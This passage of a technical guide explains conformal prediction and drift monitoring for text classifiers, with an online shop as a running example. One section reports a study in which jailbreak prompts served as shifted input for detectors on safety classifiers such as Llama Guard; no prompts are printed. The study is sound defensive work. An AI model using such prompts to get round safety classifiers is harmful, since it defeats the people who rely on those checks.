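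Lin and colleagues ran their main test on 17 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, with six possible answers per question. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another for all 272 ordered pairs, using 16 open language models and a coverage target of 90 per cent. With ordinary calibration, every model fell well below the target on some pairs, and several missed it on more than half. The new method raised median coverage for every model and made the prediction sets modestly larger. It improved coverage most where ordinary calibration had fallen furthest short and changed little where coverage was already sufficient, so it did more than enlarge every set equally. Lin and colleagues compared it mainly with ordinary conformal prediction, so it is unclear how it ranks among other repairs.

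### When the proportions of classes or sources change

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, weight each calibration text by its class instead of its content. The weight of class y is its share of the new data divided by its share of the old. The formula is the same as before, except that the new text takes the weight of whichever label is being considered. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace both this method and the one for covariate shift to weighted exchangeability.

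Developers can estimate the new class proportions from the classifier's predictions. Suppose billing and delivery complaints were equally common in the shop's old mail, and the classifier was right on 90 per cent of each. During a courier strike it labels 74 per cent of messages "delivery". If the true share of delivery complaints is d, then 0.9d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.74, so d is 80 per cent. Dividing each class's new share by its old one gives delivery complaints a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and billing complaints a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The calculation can fail if the strike also changes how customers write, because that may change the classifier's error rates.

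Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested the method on simulated data in which the shares of three classes changed from 10, 60 and 30 per cent to 30, 20 and 50 per cent. Ordinary prediction sets missed the coverage target, while weighted sets reached it with both true and estimated weights. On a dataset of wine quality ratings, sets with estimated weights did slightly worse than sets with true weights. The formal guarantee for estimated weights holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

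Class weights weaken a flag much less than text weights can. An unusual message gets the same weight as any other message with that label, so with 100 calibration texts from each class, the p-value for a delivery label can still be as low as 1.6/201.6, or 0.008. Podkopaev and Ramdas regard empty sets as a side effect of randomness in their score, and they offer a version that always includes the most likely label. That version never produces an empty set, so it is unsuitable for a system that uses empty sets as flags.

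Sometimes the mix of sources changes instead. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) keep a calibration set for each known source and train a classifier to estimate the probability that a new text came from each one. The text's p-value is the average of its p-values from the separate sets, weighted by those probabilities. For example, a message might have a p-value of 0.02 against the letters and 0.40 against the app messages. If it has a 90 per cent chance of being an app message and a 10 per cent chance of being a letter, its combined p-value is 0.36. This prevents false alarms when a known source becomes more common, while a job application unlike the texts from any known source still gets a low p-value. The method depends on the source classifier giving accurate probabilities.

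### Why unlabelled texts are not enough

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) shows why calibrating on new texts tends to fail when the classifier's own predictions are used as the true labels. The predicted label always has the lowest nonconformity score, so the threshold comes out too low. On strongly distorted CIFAR-10 images, with a target of 80 per cent, the prediction sets contained the true label only 30 per cent of the time. Calibrating on undistorted images with true labels gave 33 per cent, and calibrating on distorted images with true labels gave 81 per cent.

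Those sets contained 0.80 labels on average, so about four-fifths held only the predicted label and one-fifth were empty. Because the method compares the new predictions only with one another, the share of empty sets is the same at any strength of distortion that leaves the threshold this low, and it cannot be used to detect a shift. Siahkali and colleagues improved coverage by replacing the most uncertain predictions with random labels. On the same images, coverage rose to 78 per cent, and the average set held 4.8 of the ten labels. On heavily distorted CIFAR-100 images, coverage reached 90 per cent, but the average set held 39 labels, compared with 10 when the method was calibrated with true labels.

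In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (July 2026) prove that no method of this kind can always succeed. They consider a system that has labelled old texts and any number of unlabelled new ones, and must reach its coverage target in every class. To illustrate their construction with the shop's parcel lockers, suppose a fifth of the new mail concerns lockers, a subject absent from the old mail, and another tenth consists of ordinary delivery complaints. The shop might assign all the locker messages to the delivery team or all of them to the team for faulty goods.

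1. The old labelled texts and the new unlabelled texts are the same under both policies. A method without new labels therefore returns the same prediction sets under both, or sets with the same probabilities if it uses random numbers.
2. Under the first policy, delivery messages are 30 per cent of the mail, and two-thirds of them concern lockers. To cover 90 per cent of the class, the method must include "delivery" in the sets for at least 85 per cent of locker messages, even if it covers every ordinary delivery complaint.
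3. Under the second policy, "delivery" is wrong for every locker message. Those inclusions are useless and add 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17 labels to the average prediction set.

In general, let m be the share of texts whose class is in doubt, let μ be the share of other texts in that class, and let θ = m/(m + μ). If θ is greater than the error level ε, the method must include the doubtful label for a share (θ − ε)/θ of the doubtful texts. The useless labels then add m(θ − ε)/θ to the average set size. More unlabelled texts would not help, since the calculation assumes the new mix of texts is known exactly. The result concerns useful sets because a method could still meet the target by returning every label for every text.

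The proof allows the texts and the labelling rule to change together in any way. Han and colleagues list several assumptions that avoid the problem, without claiming that the list is complete. If the labelling rule is unchanged and texts similar to the new ones occurred before, the old labels show how to classify the new texts. If the texts within each class are unchanged, calibrating each class separately is enough. A known limit on how far the joint distribution of texts and labels can move also helps. A developer has to justify the chosen assumption from knowledge of the business or from new labels.

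Their tests, which used images and recordings of human movement but no text, show that coverage can be much lower in some classes than on average. When they calibrated on clip art of household objects and tested on photographs, average coverage was 98 per cent, but coverage in the worst class was 19 per cent. Setting a separate threshold for each class, computed from the clip art, raised the worst-class figure to 86 per cent. This barely helped when they applied a movement classifier to a dataset recorded with different sensors. Average coverage stayed near 50 per cent, and coverage in the worst class was almost zero.

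### How many new labels are needed

Han and colleagues also calculate how many new labels a system needs to meet its target in all K classes at once with probability 1 − δ. The highest threshold that n labelled texts from one class can support is their largest nonconformity score. This threshold is too low if all n scores fall within the lowest 90 per cent of scores for the class, which happens with probability 0.9ⁿ. Their method returns a finite threshold only if 0.9ⁿ is at most δ/(2K). With 60 classes and δ = 0.05, this requires 74 labels per class. The shop, with three classes, would need 46 per class.

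These are minimums, and the prediction sets are still large with that many labels. In a test with 60 classes and 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-by-class calibration, which used the same labels but lacks the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.3 times as large. Estimating the thresholds twice as precisely takes about four times as many labels. If the shop labels messages at random, rare classes increase the number it must label. For example, if faulty goods account for 5 per cent of its mail, finding 46 such complaints takes about 920 labelled messages on average.

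### Using labels as they arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the type of shift, but their method needs the true label of each text after the prediction. It then adjusts the error level:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − missₜ)

Here ε is the target miss rate, εₜ is the level used for text t, γ is a small step size, and missₜ is 1 if the prediction set left out the true label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. One miss in every ten texts leaves the level where it started. More frequent misses lower it, so later sets include more labels.

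Adding up the updates shows why long-run coverage is right. After T texts, the level has changed by γ times the expected number of misses, Tε, minus the actual number. The level cannot move far outside 0 to 1, because below 0 the set contains every label and cannot miss, while at 1 or above it is empty and must miss. With a step size of 0.01, a starting level of 0.10 and 10,000 texts, the share of misses must be within about 0.9 percentage points of the target. This holds for any sequence of texts, but only as an average, so a system with equal numbers of texts each day could meet a 10% target by including every label on nine days and none on the tenth.

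A stronger result about short periods assumed that the size of the shift was known, that the data followed a hidden Markov model (a kind of random process), and that developers did not retrain the prediction model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes these assumptions as unrealistic in practice and proves a similar bound without them.

Adaptive calibration changes the level the system compares p-values with, but not the p-values themselves. If the shop flags messages with empty prediction sets, each miss makes the flag less sensitive. Five misses in a row lower the level from 0.10 to 0.055, so the system stops flagging a message with a credibility of 0.07 at a time when the classifier is doing badly. The shop should therefore use a separate, fixed threshold for flagging. It also needs labels for a random sample of all its messages.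 If staff label only the flagged ones, the updates will reflect the miss rate on those messages, which may be very different from the overall rate.

When labels arrive in batches, a developer has to decide how many past batches to use. Using more reduces random error but includes older texts that may no longer be representative. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives a method for choosing the number automatically. Suppose the shop labels 100 messages a month and wants 90 per cent coverage. The table shows the approximate coverage error, in percentage points, if each extra month adds either 0.2 points or 1 point of error from drift.

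| Months used | Random error | Total with slow drift | Total with fast drift |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 11.9 |

Of these three windows, four months is best under slow drift and one month under fast drift. The speed of the drift is unknown, so the method estimates it by checking each window's threshold against more recent data. If the threshold from the past year covers only 80 per cent of last month's messages, the shortfall is probably too large to be random error alone, and the method counts the part beyond random error as drift. Han, Huang and Wang prove that the window it chooses is as good as the best one, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Credibility computed from such a window measures how unusual a message looks compared with recent mail, so a new topic stops raising flags once it is common among the calibration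 messages.

### Auditing the old classifier

With labels for a representative sample of new texts, a developer can restore average coverage by recalibrating, because the new calibration texts and later texts are again exchangeable. But average coverage can be good even when the classifier fails on the hardest texts. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that has memorised 90 per cent of a population and fails on everyone else. It can reach 90 per cent coverage while missing the true label for every unfamiliar case.

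One remedy trains an audit model on part of the labelled sample to predict whether the old classifier will be right about a given text. In the two-class version, the audit model's estimate replaces the classifier's probability for the class it predicted. If the classifier gives "complaint" a probability of 96 per cent but the audit model estimates only a 60 per cent chance that this is right, the probabilities become 60 per cent for "complaint" and 40 per cent for "order". The developer then calibrates on the rest of the sample, which guarantees average coverage even if the audit model is poor. Another version also sets coverage targets for groups of texts with high or low audit scores.

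Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 200 to 5,000 labels on simulated data and 200 to 2,000 on images of tissue samples. In the tissue test, 90 per cent of the new images came from the original hospital and 10 per cent from another. Ordinary recalibration met the 90 per cent coverage target on average but fell short on cases that were hard for the old classifier. The audited versions covered these cases much better and kept the prediction sets fairly small. Retraining the classifier on the same labels also improved coverage of hard cases, but the sets were larger than necessary, especially with few labels. The shifts were fairly mild, and none of the tests involved text.

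The audit score also directly flags likely mistakes. The audit model can include the distance to the training data and the classifier's probabilities among its inputs, and learn from the new labels how much each matters. It could learn, for instance, that an unusual line added by a web form doesn't cause errors. The shop would still need unadjusted credibility to find foreign texts that the classifier happens to label correctly.

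### When the model changes after calibration

The guarantee can also fail when the texts and labels stay the same but a company changes how it runs its model. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) examines two such changes, quantization and a change in temperature. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The temperature divides the model's raw scores before the softmax, so a low temperature makes the probabilities more extreme.

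The tests covered eight small language models at 12 settings, which combined three levels of precision with four temperatures. The table shows coverage, with a target of 90 per cent, when the models ran at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5. The middle and last columns show coverage after calibration at the other 11 settings. All figures are averages over the eight models.

| Task | Calibrated at the same setting | At another setting, on average | At the worst other setting |
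|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (text classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The text classification task was the least affected of these three, but results varied widely between models. At another setting, average coverage ranged from 79.5 per cent for one model to 94.6 per cent for another. In another test, which averaged over the temperatures in use, the worst calibration settings reduced one model's coverage on this task to 22 per cent.

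The shop's classifier gives scores of 3 for billing, 1 for delivery and 0 for faulty goods. At a temperature of 2, these become probabilities of 63, 23 and 14 per cent. At 0.5, they become 98, 2 and less than 1 per cent. If the nonconformity score is one minus the probability, lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 raises the nonconformity score for delivery from 0.77 to 0.98. A threshold calibrated at the higher temperature may then exclude delivery even when it is the right label. The nonconformity score for billing, the predicted label, falls from 0.37 to 0.02, which raises credibility. The system therefore leaves out more true labels and flags fewer texts.

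This is the easiest failure to repair, because the existing calibration labels are still correct. The developer only has to run the same calibration texts through the changed model and recompute the threshold. If the setting is unknown at the time of use, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating at every possible setting and using the largest threshold. This restored the target coverage in nearly all their main tests but made the prediction sets larger. Using the largest threshold amounts to giving each label its highest p-value across the settings, so credibility can only rise and fewer predictions are flagged.

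## Setting a threshold and monitoring incoming text

A credibility threshold limits the average share of in-domain texts that the system flags, but it does not limit the share of flags that are wrong, because that share also depends on how common out-of-domain texts are.

### What a threshold of 0.05 costs

Suppose the online shop receives 10,000 messages, uses a threshold of 0.05, and catches 60 per cent of foreign messages. The table shows the case where false alarms reach their limit of 5 per cent.

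| Foreign messages | False alarms | Foreign messages flagged | Foreign messages missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 450 | 600 | 400 | 57% |
| 100 | 495 | 60 | 40 | 11% |

Whether 11 per cent is good enough depends on how much time mistakes take to fix. Suppose it takes one minute to read a flagged message and 20 minutes to sort out a foreign message that nobody caught. In the month with 100 foreign messages, a threshold of 0.05 has staff spend 555 minutes reading and saves them 1,200, a net gain of 645. If a threshold of 0.01 catches only 40 per cent of foreign messages, they spend 139 minutes reading and save 800, a net gain of 661. The 0.01 threshold is therefore slightly better, even though it misses 20 more foreign messages. In the month with 1,000 foreign messages, the 0.05 threshold is much better, with a net gain of 10,950 minutes compared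 with 7,510 at 0.01.

One alternative is to set a target α for the expected share of flags that are wrong, called the false discovery rate, and let the threshold vary. The standard procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m texts from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k texts. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, proved that this procedure controls the false discovery rate for conformal p-values when each text has a single p-value from a score that needs no label, such as the distance to the nearest training text. The proof was not obvious because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, p-values that share a calibration set are not independent. This guarantee, like the limit on false alarms, is therefore an average over calibration sets.

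The procedure also needs a large calibration set. To flag 60 of 10,000 messages with a target of 10 per cent, the 60th smallest p-value must be at most 60 × 0.1/10,000, or 0.0006. A p-value that small requires at least 1,666 calibration texts.

### From single flags to a change in the stream

The total number of flags is stronger evidence that the shop's mail has changed than any single flag, since up to one ordinary message in twenty gets flagged. With no foreign messages, the expected number of flags in 10,000 messages is at most 500, and chance typically moves the count by about 22. The 1,050 flags in the table's first row are far above that range.

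The 555 flags in the second row are harder to interpret. They would be fairly unusual if the false-alarm rate were exactly 5 per cent, but with 999 calibration texts the long-run rate could easily be 5.5 per cent, which would give about 550 flags even if the incoming text had not changed. The shop should therefore compare the count with one from an ordinary month, not with the 500 expected at the nominal rate.

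Counting flags also misses changes above the threshold. If a typical message's credibility falls from 0.6 to 0.3, few extra messages may drop below 0.05, even though the distribution has clearly shifted. Tests that compare whole distributions can detect such changes. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways to detect a shift and got the best results from statistical tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier.

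In what follows, a flag concerns one text and an alarm concerns the whole stream.

### Comparing a sliding window with a fixed reference

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how much the distributions of two sets of numbers differ. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applies it to a stream of classifier scores in four steps.

1. Store the scores of 100 or more texts while the system is working normally. This reference stays fixed.
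2. Keep the scores of the latest 100 texts in a window, and drop the oldest whenever a new text arrives.
3. For every value x, compute the share of reference scores at or below x and the share of window scores at or below x. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares.
4. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a threshold.

Suppose 30 per cent of the shop's reference messages have a credibility of 0.3 or less, but 62 per cent of the latest 100 do. If no other credibility value gives a larger gap, D is 0.32.

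Textbook thresholds for D are designed for a single comparison, but a monitor makes a new comparison for every text, so it has many more chances to raise a false alarm. Leong instead ran 50 streams with no shift, recorded the largest D in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. This threshold accounts for the overlap between successive windows, but it limits false alarms only over streams of about the same length.

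The number of reference scores strongly affects both the threshold and the test's ability to detect shift. For one classifier, the threshold was 0.29 with 100 reference scores and 0.19 with 500. When shifted texts gradually rose to 30 per cent of the stream, the test detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores and in all 10 with 500.

KSWIN, an earlier detector from *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020), takes both samples from recent data, so slow drift can enter both and go unnoticed. Using a fixed reference sample prevents this.

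### Betting that the stream has changed

A conformal test martingale turns monitoring into a game of chance. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the p-values of incoming texts are not spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the stream has not changed, they are spread evenly and no strategy can expect to win, so a large fortune is evidence of a change. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the gambler's money after each text by

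h(p) = 1 + b(p − 0.5)

where b is −1 for a bet on low p-values, 1 for a bet on high ones and 0 for no bet. With b = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple strategy for the gambler, who does not know in advance which bet will pay.

1. Divide the money equally among three accounts, one for each value of b.
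2. Before each text, take 1 per cent from every account and share it equally among the three, so that none runs dry.
3. Compute the text's p-value by ranking it among the calibration texts and all earlier arrivals, with ties broken at random.
4. Multiply each account by its own h(p).
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 100.

If a change leaves the p-values evenly spread between 0 and 0.5, the account used to bet on low values grows a hundredfold in about 21 texts.

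In an unchanged stream, the probability that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at 100 would finish with more than one unit on average, which is impossible with fair bets. This limit holds no matter how long the monitor runs, unlike the threshold for the sliding window.

Credibility is unsuitable for these bets because it is the largest of several p-values. It therefore tends to be high for ordinary texts, and a gambler who bet on high values could make money even if nothing had changed. The test needs either the p-value of the true label or a p-value from a score that ignores labels. Vovk and colleagues tried both kinds on wine ratings, with a model trained on white wines and a stream that switched to red. With a score based on distance to the nearest training example, the median alarm came after 29 red wines. Scores based on prediction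 errors, which require labels, took between 55 and 720. However, the distance score also reacts to changes that the model can handle without retraining.

A weakness of this method is that the gambler slowly loses money while nothing changes and must win it back when something does. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) found that the median delay of one such detector grew roughly ninefold when the change came after 4,000 ordinary observations. The paper's own method divides the starting money among many gamblers who begin at different times, and it detected late changes two to five times faster. An older remedy, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, divides the current total by the total at each earlier point, adds up the ratios, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches c. It has a weaker guarantee, which is that at least c texts pass, on average, before the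 first false alarm. With 1,000 messages a week and c = 10,000, the shop should expect an average of at least ten weeks before a false alarm.

Ranking each text among all earlier arrivals causes another problem, because texts that arrive after a change join the comparison group and make later ones look normal. A fixed calibration set avoids this but makes the p-values dependent on each other. Kuang and Xia (2026) worked out this dependence exactly in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*. With 19 calibration texts, the first new text has a 1 in 20 chance of being stranger than all of them. If it is, the calibration texts are probably more ordinary than usual, and the chance that the next text is also stranger than all 19 rises to 2 in 21. Bets that use these corrected chances keep the limit on false alarms. Kuang and Xia also show that bets on high or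 low values can miss a change in which scores become more extreme in both directions. They add a separate bet for this case. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect such a change without modification.

Neither test shows whether a change is harmful. In *WATCH*, a shift in medical-expenditure data slightly increased coverage, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm. Martingales can also miss harmful changes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a change in class proportions that cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent. When the change came early in the stream, only a small fraction of 50 martingales detected it. When it was present from the start, the martingales did not grow because they had no earlier data to compare it with.

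Labels make it possible to diagnose what has changed. Prinster and colleagues run one martingale on the inputs alone and another on labelled examples, with weights that correct for changed inputs. If only the second raises an alarm, the labelling rule has probably changed. On three tabular datasets, the second martingale took 116 to 190 observations on average to detect such a change, while a comparable method that tracked the rate of missed labels took 537 to 803. Both methods needed the true label after every prediction, which few text systems have. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect failures by monitoring disagreement between models, without raising alarms during harmless shifts.

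### A test on safety classifiers

Leong's study is the closest test of stream monitoring on text. It used four classifiers that label prompts to language models as safe or unsafe: two small ones built on DeBERTa and two large ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules). Combining the classifiers and collections with two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 runs.

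The sliding-window test succeeded in 86.8 per cent of runs, meaning that it raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100, the mean delay in successful runs was 39.7 texts. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, so all the failures were false alarms. Delays ranged from 24 texts for one DeBERTa classifier on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore.

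Leong cautions that these figures measure how well the alarm detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so even a classifier that labelled every prompt correctly would have set off the alarm.

The change was also abrupt and complete. In a simulation with one classifier, the test detected 80 per cent of changes only when shifted prompts made up at least 20 per cent of the stream. It could easily miss a data leak that accounted for a tenth of the shop's mail. CUSUM, a running total of small deviations, detected shifted prompts at 4 per cent of the stream, but only after about 930 texts. On more varied harmless prompts, it raised a false alarm in every stream in one run, but its false alarms hardly increased in another. Leong did not find out why the two runs differed.

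The sliding window also raised more false alarms on varied traffic. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate for one DeBERTa classifier rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. Resetting the threshold on the mixed prompts lowered it to 2.6 per cent. A shop that sets its threshold on letters alone should expect a similar rise in false alarms when app messages arrive.

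After an alarm, Leong tried to restore coverage with weighted conformal prediction, which requires a second classifier to tell old prompts from new. For three of the four safety classifiers, this second classifier separated the two groups perfectly. Every calibration prompt then received the same minimum weight, so the weighting made no correction. The failure is easy to overlook because the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which is normally a good sign.

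Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised Llama Guard's coverage on jailbreaks from 55.5 to 88.5 per cent and ShieldGemma's from 69.0 to 89.5 per cent, close to the 90 per cent target. But the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the labels had changed as well as the mix of texts. Leong did not measure the size of the prediction sets, so some of the gain in coverage may come from sets that contain both labels.

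### Labelling a random sample

Both an alarm and a long period without one are reasons to look at labels. If staff label only the flagged messages, they cannot find the classifier's mistakes among the accepted ones. In the shop's earlier batch of 1,000 messages, 52 of the 90 errors were among the 895 accepted messages, and the other 38 were among the 105 flagged ones.

The shop can estimate that total by labelling every flagged message and a random 100 of the accepted ones. Each sampled message represents 8.95 accepted messages, so if the sample contains six errors, the shop would estimate 54 errors among all accepted messages. Adding the 38 errors among the flagged messages gives 92, close to the true total of 90. The typical sampling error is about 20, compared with about 27 for a random 100 drawn from all 1,000 messages.

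More generally, the shop can sample some messages more heavily than others if it records each message's chance of selection and counts each error as one divided by that chance. Every message needs some chance, because weighting cannot make up for messages that had no chance of selection. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide the data into groups and sample likely errors more often within each group. With 50 labels from a breast-cancer dataset, sampling likely errors more often was slightly less efficient than plain random sampling when used alone, but 1.65 times as efficient when combined with grouping. The combination did not perform best on every dataset.

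Labeling a random sample of messages also reveals changes in how messages should be labeled, which no score computed from the text can detect. In the earlier example of the reassigned fee disputes, the classifier would get about 4 of 100 randomly sampled messages wrong before the change and about 14 after it. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) recommends reserving some labels for regular checks and collecting more after surprising observations.

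For the shop, a workable routine has five steps.

1. Set the flag threshold and the alarm threshold on recent mail that includes every usual source.
2. Each week, label all the flagged messages and a random sample of the accepted ones.
3. Estimate the overall error rate, and compare it with earlier weeks.
4. After an alarm, label an extra random sample of the mail that arrived since the change began.
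5. Recalibrate if flags have become more frequent but errors have not. Retrain if errors have risen, and add a class if the new messages fit none of the existing ones.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a similar routine on a safety classifier. Small added models estimated whether each of the classifier's decisions was correct. After an alarm, they audited 300 newly labelled examples and used them to refit the added models. They accepted the update only if it kept the rates of both missed violations and wrongly blocked content within 5 percentage points of the earlier standard on 300 other examples. If the update failed this test, they enlarged the audit, up to three times, before turning to retraining. The routine repaired 79 of 100 simulated shifts without retraining the classifier, using a median of 600 labels. Many of these shifts had done little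 damage, though, since only 44 of the 79 updates caught a larger share of violations than the models they replaced.

In an experiment that introduced several shifts one after another, two of the later ones set off no alarm. Labels were collected only after an alarm, so nobody could tell whether those two shifts were harmless. Labeling a random sample of texts each week would have provided the labels needed to check.

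After retraining, the shop must compute new calibration and reference scores on held-out messages and reset both thresholds.
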